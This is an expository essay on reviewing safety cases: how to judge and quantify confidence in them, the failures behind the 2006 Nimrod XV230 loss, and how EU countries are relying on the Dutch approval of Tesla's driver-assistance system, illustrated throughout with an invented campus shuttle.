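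An assessor can already use an AI model for tasks where a person can quickly catch its mistakes, such as listing unsupported claims, undefined terms and documents with the wrong version number. The model can also suggest defeaters, since one good suggestion might prevent a collision and rejecting a poor one takes about a minute. If the model raises no objections, the assessor should give that little weight until someone has measured how often it misses real faults. The assessor also needs a sensor maker's permission before putting that company's confidential reports into an outside company's model.

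Developers can use the same models to write assurance cases. According to Yu and colleagues, researchers had used language models to generate assurance cases and defeaters before trying them for reviews. This makes Leveson's objection more serious, because a developer can use a model to write an argument that the shuttle is safe without first finding out whether it is. If the assessor then uses the same model for the review, the review may well miss the same problems as the case.

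A developer with access to the assessor's model could also keep revising the text until the objections stop, without changing the shuttle. Assessors can make this harder by keeping their prompts private and using a different model. They should also spend some of the time they save at the crossing, preferably early in the morning when the sprinklers are on.

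## Judging how much confidence a case deserves

After reviewing the shuttle's case, an assessor has to tell the authority how far to trust it. The assessor cannot be certain whether the top claim, that the risk of striking a pedestrian at the crossing is acceptably low, is true. Some researchers want assessors to state the remaining doubt as a percentage. Others think a percentage makes the doubt look better understood than it is.

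### Confidence and failure rates

An assessor with 95% confidence in a claim sees a 5% chance that the claim is false. This does not mean that the shuttle fails 5% of the time. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares this to a forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose predictions of sun have been wrong one time in 20. The 95% describes the reliability of the forecast rather than the amount of sun to expect.

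People confuse the two figures most easily when the claim itself contains a rate. Suppose the developer claims that the shuttle will have no more than one collision per million hours. An assessor with 95% confidence in that claim sees a 5% chance that the rate is higher, but hasn't said how much higher. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine the two figures like this:

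*R* = *P* × *R*(right) + (1 − *P*) × *R*(wrong)

*P* is confidence in the argument, and the other two terms are the risk if the argument is right and the risk if it is wrong. With 95% confidence and invented rates of one collision per million hours if the argument is right and 100 if it is wrong, the overall risk is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or about six per million hours. Most of that comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Raising confidence to 99% would cut the risk to about two. If confidence stayed at 95%, making the shuttle ten times safer when the argument is right would only cut the risk to about five. The rate if the argument is wrong is very hard to estimate, however, because nobody yet knows what the mistake is.

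An assessor's confidence also differs from the 95% in the detector's test report, which allows only for luck in the trials.

Engineers rely on prior confidence even when they never write it down. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that if engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about 50%. On that basis, showing that an airliner's critical systems fail no more than once in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years of testing. If engineers already have strong reasons to believe the design contains no critical faults, the same number of failure-free hours can justify expecting about ten times as many more.

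### Two calculations

Suppose the shuttle's top claim depends on all ten of its subclaims being true, and the assessor has 95% confidence in each. If the subclaims are independent, confidence in the top claim is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

If the ten claims, each held with 95% confidence, are not independent, the confidence that all of them are true can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if all the doubt has one source, so that the claims are either all true or all false. This would be the case if a single laboratory produced all ten reports and the assessor's only worry was whether that laboratory is honest. It is 50% if no two of the claims can be false at once, because the ten doubts of 5% then add up. An assessor who reports 60% has assumed that the claims are independent, perhaps without noticing.

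Long arguments need extremely high confidence in each part. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calculated this in two ways for a seven-component fragment of a case about whether an AI model could help people carry out cyberattacks. To reach 95% confidence in the top claim, each component needed about 99.3%. To reach the same 95% in an argument with 300 independent and necessary pieces of evidence, each piece would need about 99.98%, which is a doubt of roughly one in 6,000, and nobody can judge evidence such as a brake report that finely.

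Confidence can also rise when several pieces of evidence support the same claim. Suppose a track test and a simulation each support the claim that the shuttle stops for people who step out suddenly, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that both are misleading is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

But suppose both tests assume the same walking speed for pedestrians, and that this assumption accounts for five of the ten percentage points of doubt about each test. There is then a 5% chance that the assumption is false and both tests mislead. In the other 95% of cases, each test independently has about a 5.3% chance of misleading, so both mislead about 0.28% of the time. The total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0028, or about 5.3%, which is more than five times the first answer. A third test that uses the same walking speed could not bring the total below 5%, but checking that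 speed by filming people at the crossing for a morning might.

### Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer methods

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing affects another. The analyst supplies starting probabilities and tables of how likely each outcome is given the nodes that affect it. Software then uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability at every node when new evidence comes in.

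A small network for the shuttle's brakes could have three nodes: whether the braking claim is true, whether the speed sensor on the test track is accurate, and whether the shuttle passes the test. Suppose engineers start with 90% confidence in the claim and 95% in the sensor. With an accurate sensor, good brakes always pass and bad brakes pass 5% of the time. With a faulty sensor, good and bad brakes each pass half the time. After a pass, confidence in the claim rises from 90% to about 99.2%. If somebody then discovers that the sensor was faulty, confidence falls back to 90%, because the shuttle was equally likely to pass with good or bad brakes. If the detector trials used the same sensor, the analyst could add an arrow from the sensor to those trials, and the discovery would reduce confidence in both the braking claim and the detector claim.

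Bayesian networks can represent doubts that several claims share, which multiplying the confidence in each claim ignores. But a safety argument does not show these dependencies, so software cannot derive a good network from a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram, and a person has to identify dependencies such as a shared speed sensor.

Dempster-Shafer theory lets an analyst leave some belief uncommitted. An assessor might assign 0.7 to "the detector claim is true", 0.1 to "it is false" and 0.2 to neither. This separates ignorance from balanced evidence, which both look like 50% in ordinary probability. Dempster's original rule combines two opinions by multiplying every pair of values, discarding the pairs that contradict each other and scaling up the rest. Combining this opinion with a second one of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 gives about 0.86 true, 0.07 false and 0.07 uncommitted. The rule assumes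 that the two sources are independent. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, and methods for safety cases use several of them, so two analysts can start with the same opinions and reach different results.

Both approaches need a lot of input. Suppose a method requires four numbers for each piece of evidence at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above. A case with 300 pieces of evidence and 200 claims then needs 300 × 4 + 200 × 3 = 1,800 numbers. Estimating them at two minutes each would take 60 hours, and most would be opinions. Some published methods need more. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes one that adds at least 51 GSN elements for each piece of evidence, or at least 15,300 for this case.

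*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes using language models to simulate a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities. This would save time and make the estimates easier to reproduce, but it would not make them accurate. Graydon and Holloway note that a method that always returned "medium" would also be perfectly repeatable.

### Baconian probability

Baconian probability counts doubts instead of relying on estimates. If reviewers have raised eight defeaters against a claim and the developer has resolved six, confidence is "six out of eight", written 6|8. This measures progress in eliminating the known reasons for doubt and does not mean the claim has a 75% chance of being true. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting the reasons it might be false.

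A score of 6|8, meaning that six of eight identified defeaters (doubts about the case) have been resolved, is easy to produce and directs the reader to the two still open. But it gives a doubt about undetected brake failure the same weight as one about an unusual umbrella. A developer could turn 6|8 into 96|98 by raising and resolving 90 trivial defeaters, while one who finds a serious ninth defeater drops to 6|9 and appears to have a weaker case than before. The authority should therefore read the list of defeaters and give the score little weight.

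### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced their own approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) they argue that confidence "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement", and in their method numbers come last:

1. The assessor checks that each claim follows from the claims below it. A "side-claim" states why those lower claims are enough. For the shuttle's stopping claim, one side-claim would be that the perception and decision teams mean the same thing by "detection".
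2. Developers and assessors look for defeaters. The developer answers each one, or shows that the remaining risk is negligible.
3. Only when the argument has passed both checks does anybody estimate probabilities.

The standard for passing is demanding. Everyone must be confident that no credible new information would change the decision.

Assessors also have to ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One measure, which the statistician I. J. Good developed with Alan Turing during wartime codebreaking, compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Thirty trials without a miss are only 1.3 times as likely with a detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 as with one that misses one in 100, so they do little to show which detector is being tested. Three hundred trials without a miss are 15 times as likely with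 the better detector.

Bloomfield and Rushby at first calculated confidence in an upper claim by multiplying the confidences of the claims below it or adding their doubts. In August 2025 they stopped recommending those calculations for general use, because the formulas didn't take into account why the lower claims supported the upper one. The replacement uses different formulas for different relationships between the claims. Here are some of the results for three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

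| Relationship between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and the most cautious assumption applies | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the concerns | Average of the three | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but their doubts overlap completely | Highest of the three | 90% |
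| Each supports the whole claim independently | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% |

The choice of row matters far more here than whether a subclaim deserves 85% or 87%, and the assessor has to understand the argument to make that choice.

The new method can still give odd answers. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by their 90% confidence that the two are different and independent enough, and get 89.5%. They take this to mean that a second kind of evidence adds little when its independence is doubtful, but the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so the developer could raise the figure by deleting the analysis. The cautious rule for overlapping evidence, which keeps the higher figure,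 would have left it at 95%.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined 12 published techniques for calculating confidence: five based on Bayesian networks, six on Dempster-Shafer theory or related ideas, and one on weighted averages. They reproduced the worked examples for ten, but the papers on the other two contained no example they could replicate. They then changed the examples, often by making one input extreme, and got implausible results from nine of the ten.

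In one Dempster-Shafer example, the number of hazards was increased to 21 and the evidence for one of them was made very bad. The score for the top claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards masked the problem. Merging 19 of the hazards into one, without changing the system or what anybody knew about it, lowered the score to 0.08. A shuttle developer using this technique could therefore hide a brake fault by splitting other hazards into minor variants, such as "adult in a coat" and "adult in a hat".

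One Bayesian technique hardly responded to an important input. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. Another technique scored a hazard log based on whether different people had written and checked it and whether the company held information on their competence. A log could therefore score very high even if that information showed that both people were incompetent.

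Proponents of these techniques had little evidence that they usually give good answers, though these examples do not show that they usually give bad ones, or that unaided judgement does better. One technique's results differed by roughly one step on a five-point scale from 31 master's students' judgements of sample arguments, but the researchers had used the same students' answers to set up the technique. For another, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed after a presentation that it would lead to more accurate assessments, but this only shows that it looked promising to them. Nobody had compared calculated confidence with later accidents.

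Graydon and Holloway also found that few of the papers explained how to use the result in a decision. If a technique gives the shuttle's case a confidence of 80%, the official still doesn't know whether to approve it.

### Practitioners' objections and the defenders' reply

Thirteen of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed viewed numerical methods negatively. They doubted that the methods were trustworthy and that a single number could capture a nuanced assessment. Some expected trouble defending a figure to a regulator, because it would depend on subjective inputs and people could interpret it differently. An official might reasonably ask why the detector report earned 95% and not 90%. If the official learns that a few engineers agreed on the figure informally, they may start to doubt the rest of the case, including parts that don't depend on the number.

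Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples work because the techniques calculate confidence in unsound arguments. Under Assurance 2.0, an assessor would reject the claim about the badly supported hazard and return the case before calculating confidence. They also defend numbers on the grounds that verbal estimates can be ambiguous. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. They concede that numbers can mislead too. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on low risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

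The reply works well for extreme examples, since no competent assessor would accept a hazard list that deserved 0.1% confidence. It works less well for a claim that the assessor only half believes, because the result depends on a yes-or-no judgement made before the calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby showed that their method avoids the known counterexamples, but they did not test whether different assessors would reach similar figures with it, or whether systems whose cases receive higher figures are safer.

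In 2024 they wrote that the absolute values of their numbers "carry little significance" and that the purpose was to compare arguments, or parts of one argument. Developers can sensibly use the numbers this way. If a rough calculation suggests that most of the doubt comes from the assumption about walking speed, the developer knows to film the crossing before paying for another track test. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* similarly found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but reported that trying can improve the case. If an authority required 95% for approval, it would be relying on the absolute value, and developers would soon learn which inputs to adjust to reach it.

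### What an assessor can record instead

An assessor can give the authority a list of the remaining doubts, with what would happen if each proved justified and what condition would make its risk tolerable. For the shuttle, part of the list might look like this.

| Open doubt | Consequence if it is justified | Condition on approval |
|---|---|---|
| No detector trial took place in low winter sun | The shuttle may see a pedestrian late or not at all | No service in the first and last two hours of daylight from November to February, until the developer has run trials |
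| The rain sensor cannot detect water from a sprinkler or burst pipe | The shuttle may need more than 12 metres to stop | Staff inspect the crossing before the first run, and the campus waters its lawns after the last |
| The camera and lidar may miss the same people more often than the developer assumed | The shuttle may not brake for somebody on the crossing | The developer reports every joint miss within a day, and service stops until it has explained the cause |

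Bloomfield and Rushby's three categories can help to sort the remaining doubts. A significant doubt is too serious to leave open, so the developer has to remove or reduce it before approval. A minor doubt is tolerable alone, but many together may not be, so somebody has to keep count. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten might be acceptable where 100 would not. A doubt is negligible if even many similar ones would not matter.

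The list of doubts still depends on judgement, and two assessors might disagree about whether the winter sun is a significant doubt or a minor one. But the official can see what they disagree about and ask the developer for trials in January. If the assessors had instead put their confidence at 93% and 88%, the official would first have to find out why their figures differed.

The list should still include measured values, such as the detector's miss rate or the stopping distance with one brake circuit. The assessor should state what each value measures and which doubts it does not address.

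## Two approvals examined: the Nimrod aircraft and Tesla in Europe

A list of open doubts is useful only if the people who make the decision read it. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft left many hazards unresolved, including the fire hazard that led to the loss of an aircraft in 2006. The organisations that received the case signed it off without finding out how many hazards remained unresolved. European governments face a different question in 2026, which is how far they can rely on the Dutch authority's assessment of Tesla's driver-assistance system.

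### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was supporting troops in Helmand Province, Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave (2013) described its last minutes in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. Within 90 seconds of finishing air-to-air refuelling, the crew had two warnings, one for fire in the bomb bay. They followed their drills and turned towards Kandahar, but the fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that nobody could reach in flight. Six minutes after the first fire warning, the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people on board.

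The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to lead an independent inquiry, and he published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Fuel had reached the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air from the engines. Manufacturers had brought fuel and heat together in three steps. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. In about 1979 British Aerospace added an air-conditioning system that used the hot air, and in about 1989 it added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling, and that a leak from a coupling between fuel pipes was the next most likely source.

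If the fuel did overflow, the accident could have happened without any part of the aircraft breaking. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the duct and the valve that released the fuel both worked as designed, and the crew and maintenance staff did their jobs correctly. An engineer who checked each part for ways it could fail might have passed both, because the danger came from how close together they were. Similarly, the assessor could see the invented shuttle's brake fault only by considering two goals together.

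### How three organisations wrote and accepted the case

Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft. BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, had already started on that aircraft's safety case and wrote the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

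BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's summary. The Military Aviation Authority also gives 40% for "Open" but "over 30%" for "Unclassified". A hazard could be in both groups, as was H73, which covered a fire started by the cross-feed duct. The share of hazards with at least one of these labels was therefore between 40% and roughly 70%.

BAE Systems handed over its work at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave the misleading impression that it had finished the task properly, and that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. Many had only a vague recommendation for "further work". In 2017 Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon".

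The ministry and QinetiQ could have discovered the gap by reading BAE Systems' reports carefully. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone with an inadequate briefing to the critical meeting, then signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

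BAE Systems first responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. QinetiQ said it would seek to learn from the report. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems then acknowledged failings in how it had applied its own procedures, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised. Haddon-Cave's criticism went further, because he thought the handover raised questions about the company's ethics.

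### False statements in the case

The safety case left hazards open and also described an aircraft that differed from the one in service. The Military Aviation Authority lists several errors, and people who worked with the Nimrod could have corrected most of them.

| Statement in the safety case | The aircraft in service | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| A system detects and suppresses fire in the affected area | The area had no such system | Anyone who looked inside, or checked the drawings |
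| The cross-feed duct operates only while the engines start | It also operated routinely in flight, to supply the extra air conditioning | Flight crew |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some sections had none, and some of it was in poor condition | Ground engineers |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight by 2006 | Anyone with the maintenance records |

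Simple arithmetic would have exposed the last error. At one leak per million flying hours, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 aircraft flying day and night. Perhaps the author meant the rate for a single coupling. If each aircraft had 300 couplings (a number chosen only for illustration), 30 leaks a year would still require 100,000 flying hours, or about 11 aircraft flying continuously.

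The claim about fire suppression may have done the most damage. A reviewer who believes the aircraft can put out a fire in that area has less reason to ask how one might start. The Military Aviation Authority similarly notes that the false claim could discourage further thought about the hazard.

None of the crews or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, gave full access to it. Nobody asked a flight engineer, who might have quickly pointed out that the duct stayed hot in flight.

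### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case only had to document what everybody already believed. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the review called the work "archaeological" because people searched for old design documents that would show the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for gaps in its safety. This is an extreme form of the confirmation bias that Leveson feared.

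The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were evidence of its safety, but much of that flying came before the aircraft and its use changed. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old when the safety case was written. From the late 1990s, the air force also flew its Nimrods more intensively, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, while repeatedly postponing their retirement.

The record was also less reassuring than people seem to have remembered. The air force had lost Nimrods before. The Military Aviation Authority mentions XW666, whose crew ditched it after mechanical and electrical failures led to a punctured fuel tank and a fire they could not suppress. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". About four months of work on the safety case remained, so there was time to re-examine every hazard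 involving hot air.

The people responsible were distracted because the ministry's support organisation was reorganising and trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. A 1998 report on the Nimrod had warned of conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Haddon-Cave criticised two senior officials for the effects of the cuts, as well as eight people in the three organisations that had worked on the safety case. He rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety" and blamed its structure, culture and procedures instead.

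### Where each reader could have caught the fault

Each group had at least one chance to find the fire hazard, or would have had one if somebody had shown it the case.

| Reader | Opportunity | Question that might have exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems' engineers | H73 reached the end of their work without a proper assessment | What could start a fire here, and what would put it out? |
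| Crews and engineers at Kinloss | A draft, if anybody had sent them one | Is this how we use and maintain the aircraft? |
| QinetiQ | The reports, before it signed | How many hazards are open, and which of them could destroy an aircraft? |
| The ministry's team, at handover | The presentation and the reports | What "further work" does each open hazard need, and who will do it? |
| The ministry's team, after handover | Its decision to class H73 as "Tolerable" | Has anybody seen the fire suppression system? |
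| Whoever considered the ruptured duct on XV227 | The four months before the case was finished | Which hazards in the safety case involve these ducts? |

None of these questions required specialist knowledge of safety cases, though they look more obvious in hindsight because H73 was one open hazard among many. A reader who asked only how many hazards were open might have received a plan to close them over the next two years. Asking which ones could destroy an aircraft would have led to H73 much sooner.

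Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. This is persuasive for the duct, since BAE Systems' engineers had already recorded the hazard. The overflow was harder to find, and the safety case did not cover it, although earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and re-enter through joints. But the ministry did not need to know every route the fuel could take, because ending use of the hot duct in flight would have removed the source of ignition for all of them.

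The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised on the day of publication (aviationnews.eu, *UK Defence Secretary Ainsworth apologises for loss of RAF Nimrod XV230*, 2009). The government later accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new independent airworthiness authority (Haddon-Cave, *Nimrod Review*, 2009). Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and proposed his SHAPED criteria to improve them. He also told organisations that outsource work to remain an "intelligent customer", one that still knows enough to judge what it is buying. A vehicle authority needs the same ability when it accepts an approval from abroad.

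### Tesla's system and the exemption it needs

Tesla's system was called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) when the Netherlands approved it, and Tesla now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. It is a driver-assistance system. Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026) quotes the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, as saying that it "is not self-driving". The system carries out several driving tasks at once, but the driver remains legally responsible and must be ready to take over immediately.

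The relevant international rules are therefore in UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver control assistance systems. Regulation No. 185, which requires a safety case, covers systems that do the whole driving task. Tesla's approval file need not be called a safety case, but it has a similar purpose, because the manufacturer supplies evidence and officials decide whether the evidence is good enough.

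Tesla also needs an exemption, because existing rules do not yet allow everything the system does. Under Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, a manufacturer can get approval for new technology in stages:

1. One country's authority assesses the system and gives it a provisional approval, valid only in that country.
2. Other EU countries may recognise this approval on their own territory.
3. The first country asks the European Commission to authorise the approval for the whole EU.
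4. The member states vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles.

RDW notes that Ford got an Article 39 approval before Tesla did, for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), the campaign group that Avenoso directs, says in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that Tesla's system would extend hands-off driving to cities and rural roads.

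A vote in favour would also affect other manufacturers. After an authorisation, Article 40 requires the Commission to adapt the underlying rules, here by proposing amendments to Regulation No. 171. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, ETSC objects that a vote on one company's product thus becomes a major policy decision, which the committee would take behind closed doors and without formal input from outside groups.

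### One assessment, twelve countries

RDW approved the system for Dutch roads on 10 April 2026. Lithuania recognised the approval in May, and Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia followed. According to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD*, Slovenia did not test the system, because EU rules let a country accept another's type approval without repeating the assessment.

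If 27 authorities each repeated a long programme of tests instead of recognising the first approval, most of the work would be duplication, and smaller authorities might not have enough specialists to do it. A manufacturer would also have to satisfy 27 sets of officials who might ask for different things. The disadvantage of recognition is that a mistake in the first assessment affects every country that accepts it.

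By October the Czech Republic had also approved the system, and Germany's transport minister supported fast approval for the whole EU, according to Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, counts 12 of the 27 member states after Italy's endorsement in November. Countries that accepted the Dutch assessment without testing the system added no technical evidence of their own, so the number of endorsements is not in itself strong evidence that the system is safe.

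### The evidence from Tesla and the Dutch authority

RDW said in 2025 that it could approve FSD Supervised only once Tesla had "convincingly demonstrated" the system's safety. EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* reports that RDW later based its approval on more than 1.6 million kilometres of testing on public roads. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that the authority carried out extensive investigations of its own, used tests to verify Tesla's data, and checked how the data had been collected. RDW concluded that the system met the requirements.

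In April, Tesla also shared an "evidence dashboard" directly with other regulators in the member states. Reuters examined this material and asked seven traffic-safety researchers to assess the methods. Claims Journal republished the investigation as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026).

Tesla had compared cars using the system, driven by its own professional engineering drivers, with all Teslas driven by ordinary owners in Europe. The engineering drivers had covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, while the owners had covered hundreds of millions. The researchers said the engineering drivers' mileage was too low to compare crash rates.

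Suppose ordinary drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles, and Tesla's drivers have covered 500,000 miles with the system. Even if the system made fatal crashes ten times as likely, they would still have about a 95% chance of driving that far without one. The 1.6 million kilometres (about a million miles) of testing behind the Dutch approval is also too little, since the chance of no fatal crash would still be about 90%. Testing on that scale can reveal how a system behaves at junctions or roadworks, but not whether it prevents deaths.

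Tesla therefore measured honking, low use of the indicators, rapid acceleration or braking, automatic emergency braking and hard cornering instead of crashes. The researchers considered honking and indicator use poor signs of danger. They said hard braking is a better sign, but that its relationship to crash rates is not well established. A car could also brake gently and still fail to detect a red light.

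The choice of drivers is another weakness. Professionals know how the system works, while an owner who has used it for a month may have started paying less attention to the road. The two groups differed both in training and in whether they used the system, so Tesla could not tell which difference explained the results. It could have learned more by following the same ordinary owners with the system on and off, on similar roads.

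All seven researchers said the study provided no evidence for Tesla's central claim, that the system prevents fatal crashes. Tesla had not sought outside peer review of its data or methods, and it did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. Reuters had already questioned Tesla's safety claims in May, in an investigation mentioned in ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*, and reported in June that the company had given European regulators misleading data.

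Faulty crash figures do not show that the system is dangerous, or that the Netherlands was wrong to approve it. RDW did its own tests and has not said how much weight, if any, it gave the dashboard. But a regulator elsewhere that received the dashboard from Tesla and had done no tests was more likely to be misled by its errors.

### Tesla's dealings with the Dutch authority

Reuters also obtained correspondence between Tesla and several regulators. During the Dutch review, Tesla repeatedly asked RDW to make its examination less intensive and tried, with some success, to set the terms and methods of the tests. RDW's staff often replied in a conciliatory tone and wrote of "shared" or "mutual" objectives. Five experts on autonomous vehicle regulation read the exchanges for Reuters and had concerns about RDW's impartiality.

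RDW did not comment on the correspondence, but told Reuters that it assesses all manufacturers' systems "objectively and independently". It said that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of an assessment and does not make the assessment less thorough.

Contact of this kind is normal and often useful. It helps, for example, if the shuttle's developer and its assessor agree on what counts as a miss before the trials begin. Friendly letters are also weak evidence of a poor review, because an official can be polite and still fail an applicant. It would be more informative to know which tests RDW had planned at the start, which ones it dropped or changed after Tesla's requests, and why. Dropping a test would not weaken the review if another test covered the same situation, but if RDW dropped one because Tesla was in a hurry, the other countries should know before they rely on the result.

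### What other authorities could see, and what they objected to

At the committee's meeting on 5 May, RDW presented its reasons for approving the system. Electrive's *EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain* (2026) reports that national authorities were then to review the information RDW had supplied before any vote. Because the committee meets in private, outsiders cannot tell whether the other authorities received detailed test results or mainly summaries. According to Reuters, other regulators are relying heavily on the Dutch research to decide how to vote.

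Officials from Nordic countries raised questions in May about speeding, winter driving and the name "Full Self-Driving". According to ETSC, Sweden indicated in June that it might oppose recognition because of how the system handles speed limits. Drivers can set it to exceed the limit, and a Belgian safety group reported in September that the system often misreads speed limits.

ETSC objected to RDW's statement that correct use of the system makes "a positive contribution" to road safety, saying that no public evidence supported it. It also pointed to two American investigations of the US version of the software, one into cars that ran red lights and one into warnings that drivers did not receive. ETSC campaigns for stricter rules, so its reading of the evidence is not neutral, but RDW could answer much of the first criticism by publishing its results.

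The objections call for different remedies, and more test mileage would settle only some of them.

| Objection | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| The name suggests that the car drives itself | A different name, which Tesla has now adopted |
| Drivers can set the system to break the speed limit | A change to the software, or a political decision to leave this to the driver |
| The system may not cope with a northern winter | Tests on snow and ice, or a restriction on use in those conditions |
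| Drivers may trust it too much | Trials with ordinary owners over several months |
| Nobody has shown a safety benefit | A fair comparison over far more miles |

The question about winter shows what recognition can miss. An assessment can be sound for the conditions it covers and still leave out something that matters a great deal in another country. A Finnish official can ask how many of the 1.6 million kilometres were driven on ice without finding any error in RDW's work.

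### The vote expected in December

EU-wide approval needs a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Prior's count puts Tesla three states short, but a government that has endorsed the system at home is not committed to voting for it in the committee. Even 15 states would not be enough if they represented less than 65% of the population, as 15 small ones would.

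The committee discussed the system at two earlier meetings without voting, and press reports of a vote in October proved wrong. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that the next meeting was moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December, with no reason given. The draft agenda for that meeting is the first to mention a possible vote. On 1 December, ETSC still wrote only that countries "may soon vote" (*Q&A*, 2026).

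According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the Commission confirmed at the start of December that Tesla had to make safety-related changes before the system could receive EU-wide approval. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was still hoping for approval that month, according to Matta's *Tesla FSD*.

The changes complicate recognition because, if Tesla alters the software, the member states will be voting on a system that differs from the one RDW approved in April. Somebody then has to work out which of the Dutch tests still apply. A new limit on the speed a driver can select might affect very few of them, but retraining the software that recognises road signs could affect many.

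### How far to rely on somebody else's review

For the Nimrod's safety case, the ministry relied partly on QinetiQ, QinetiQ had not read the reports, and both relied on BAE Systems. Because the case passed through all three organisations, it probably looked as though three sets of engineers had checked it. The twelve countries that have endorsed Tesla's system also depend heavily on one assessment, but they know this because recognition is designed to work that way, whereas the ministry believed it was getting independent advice.

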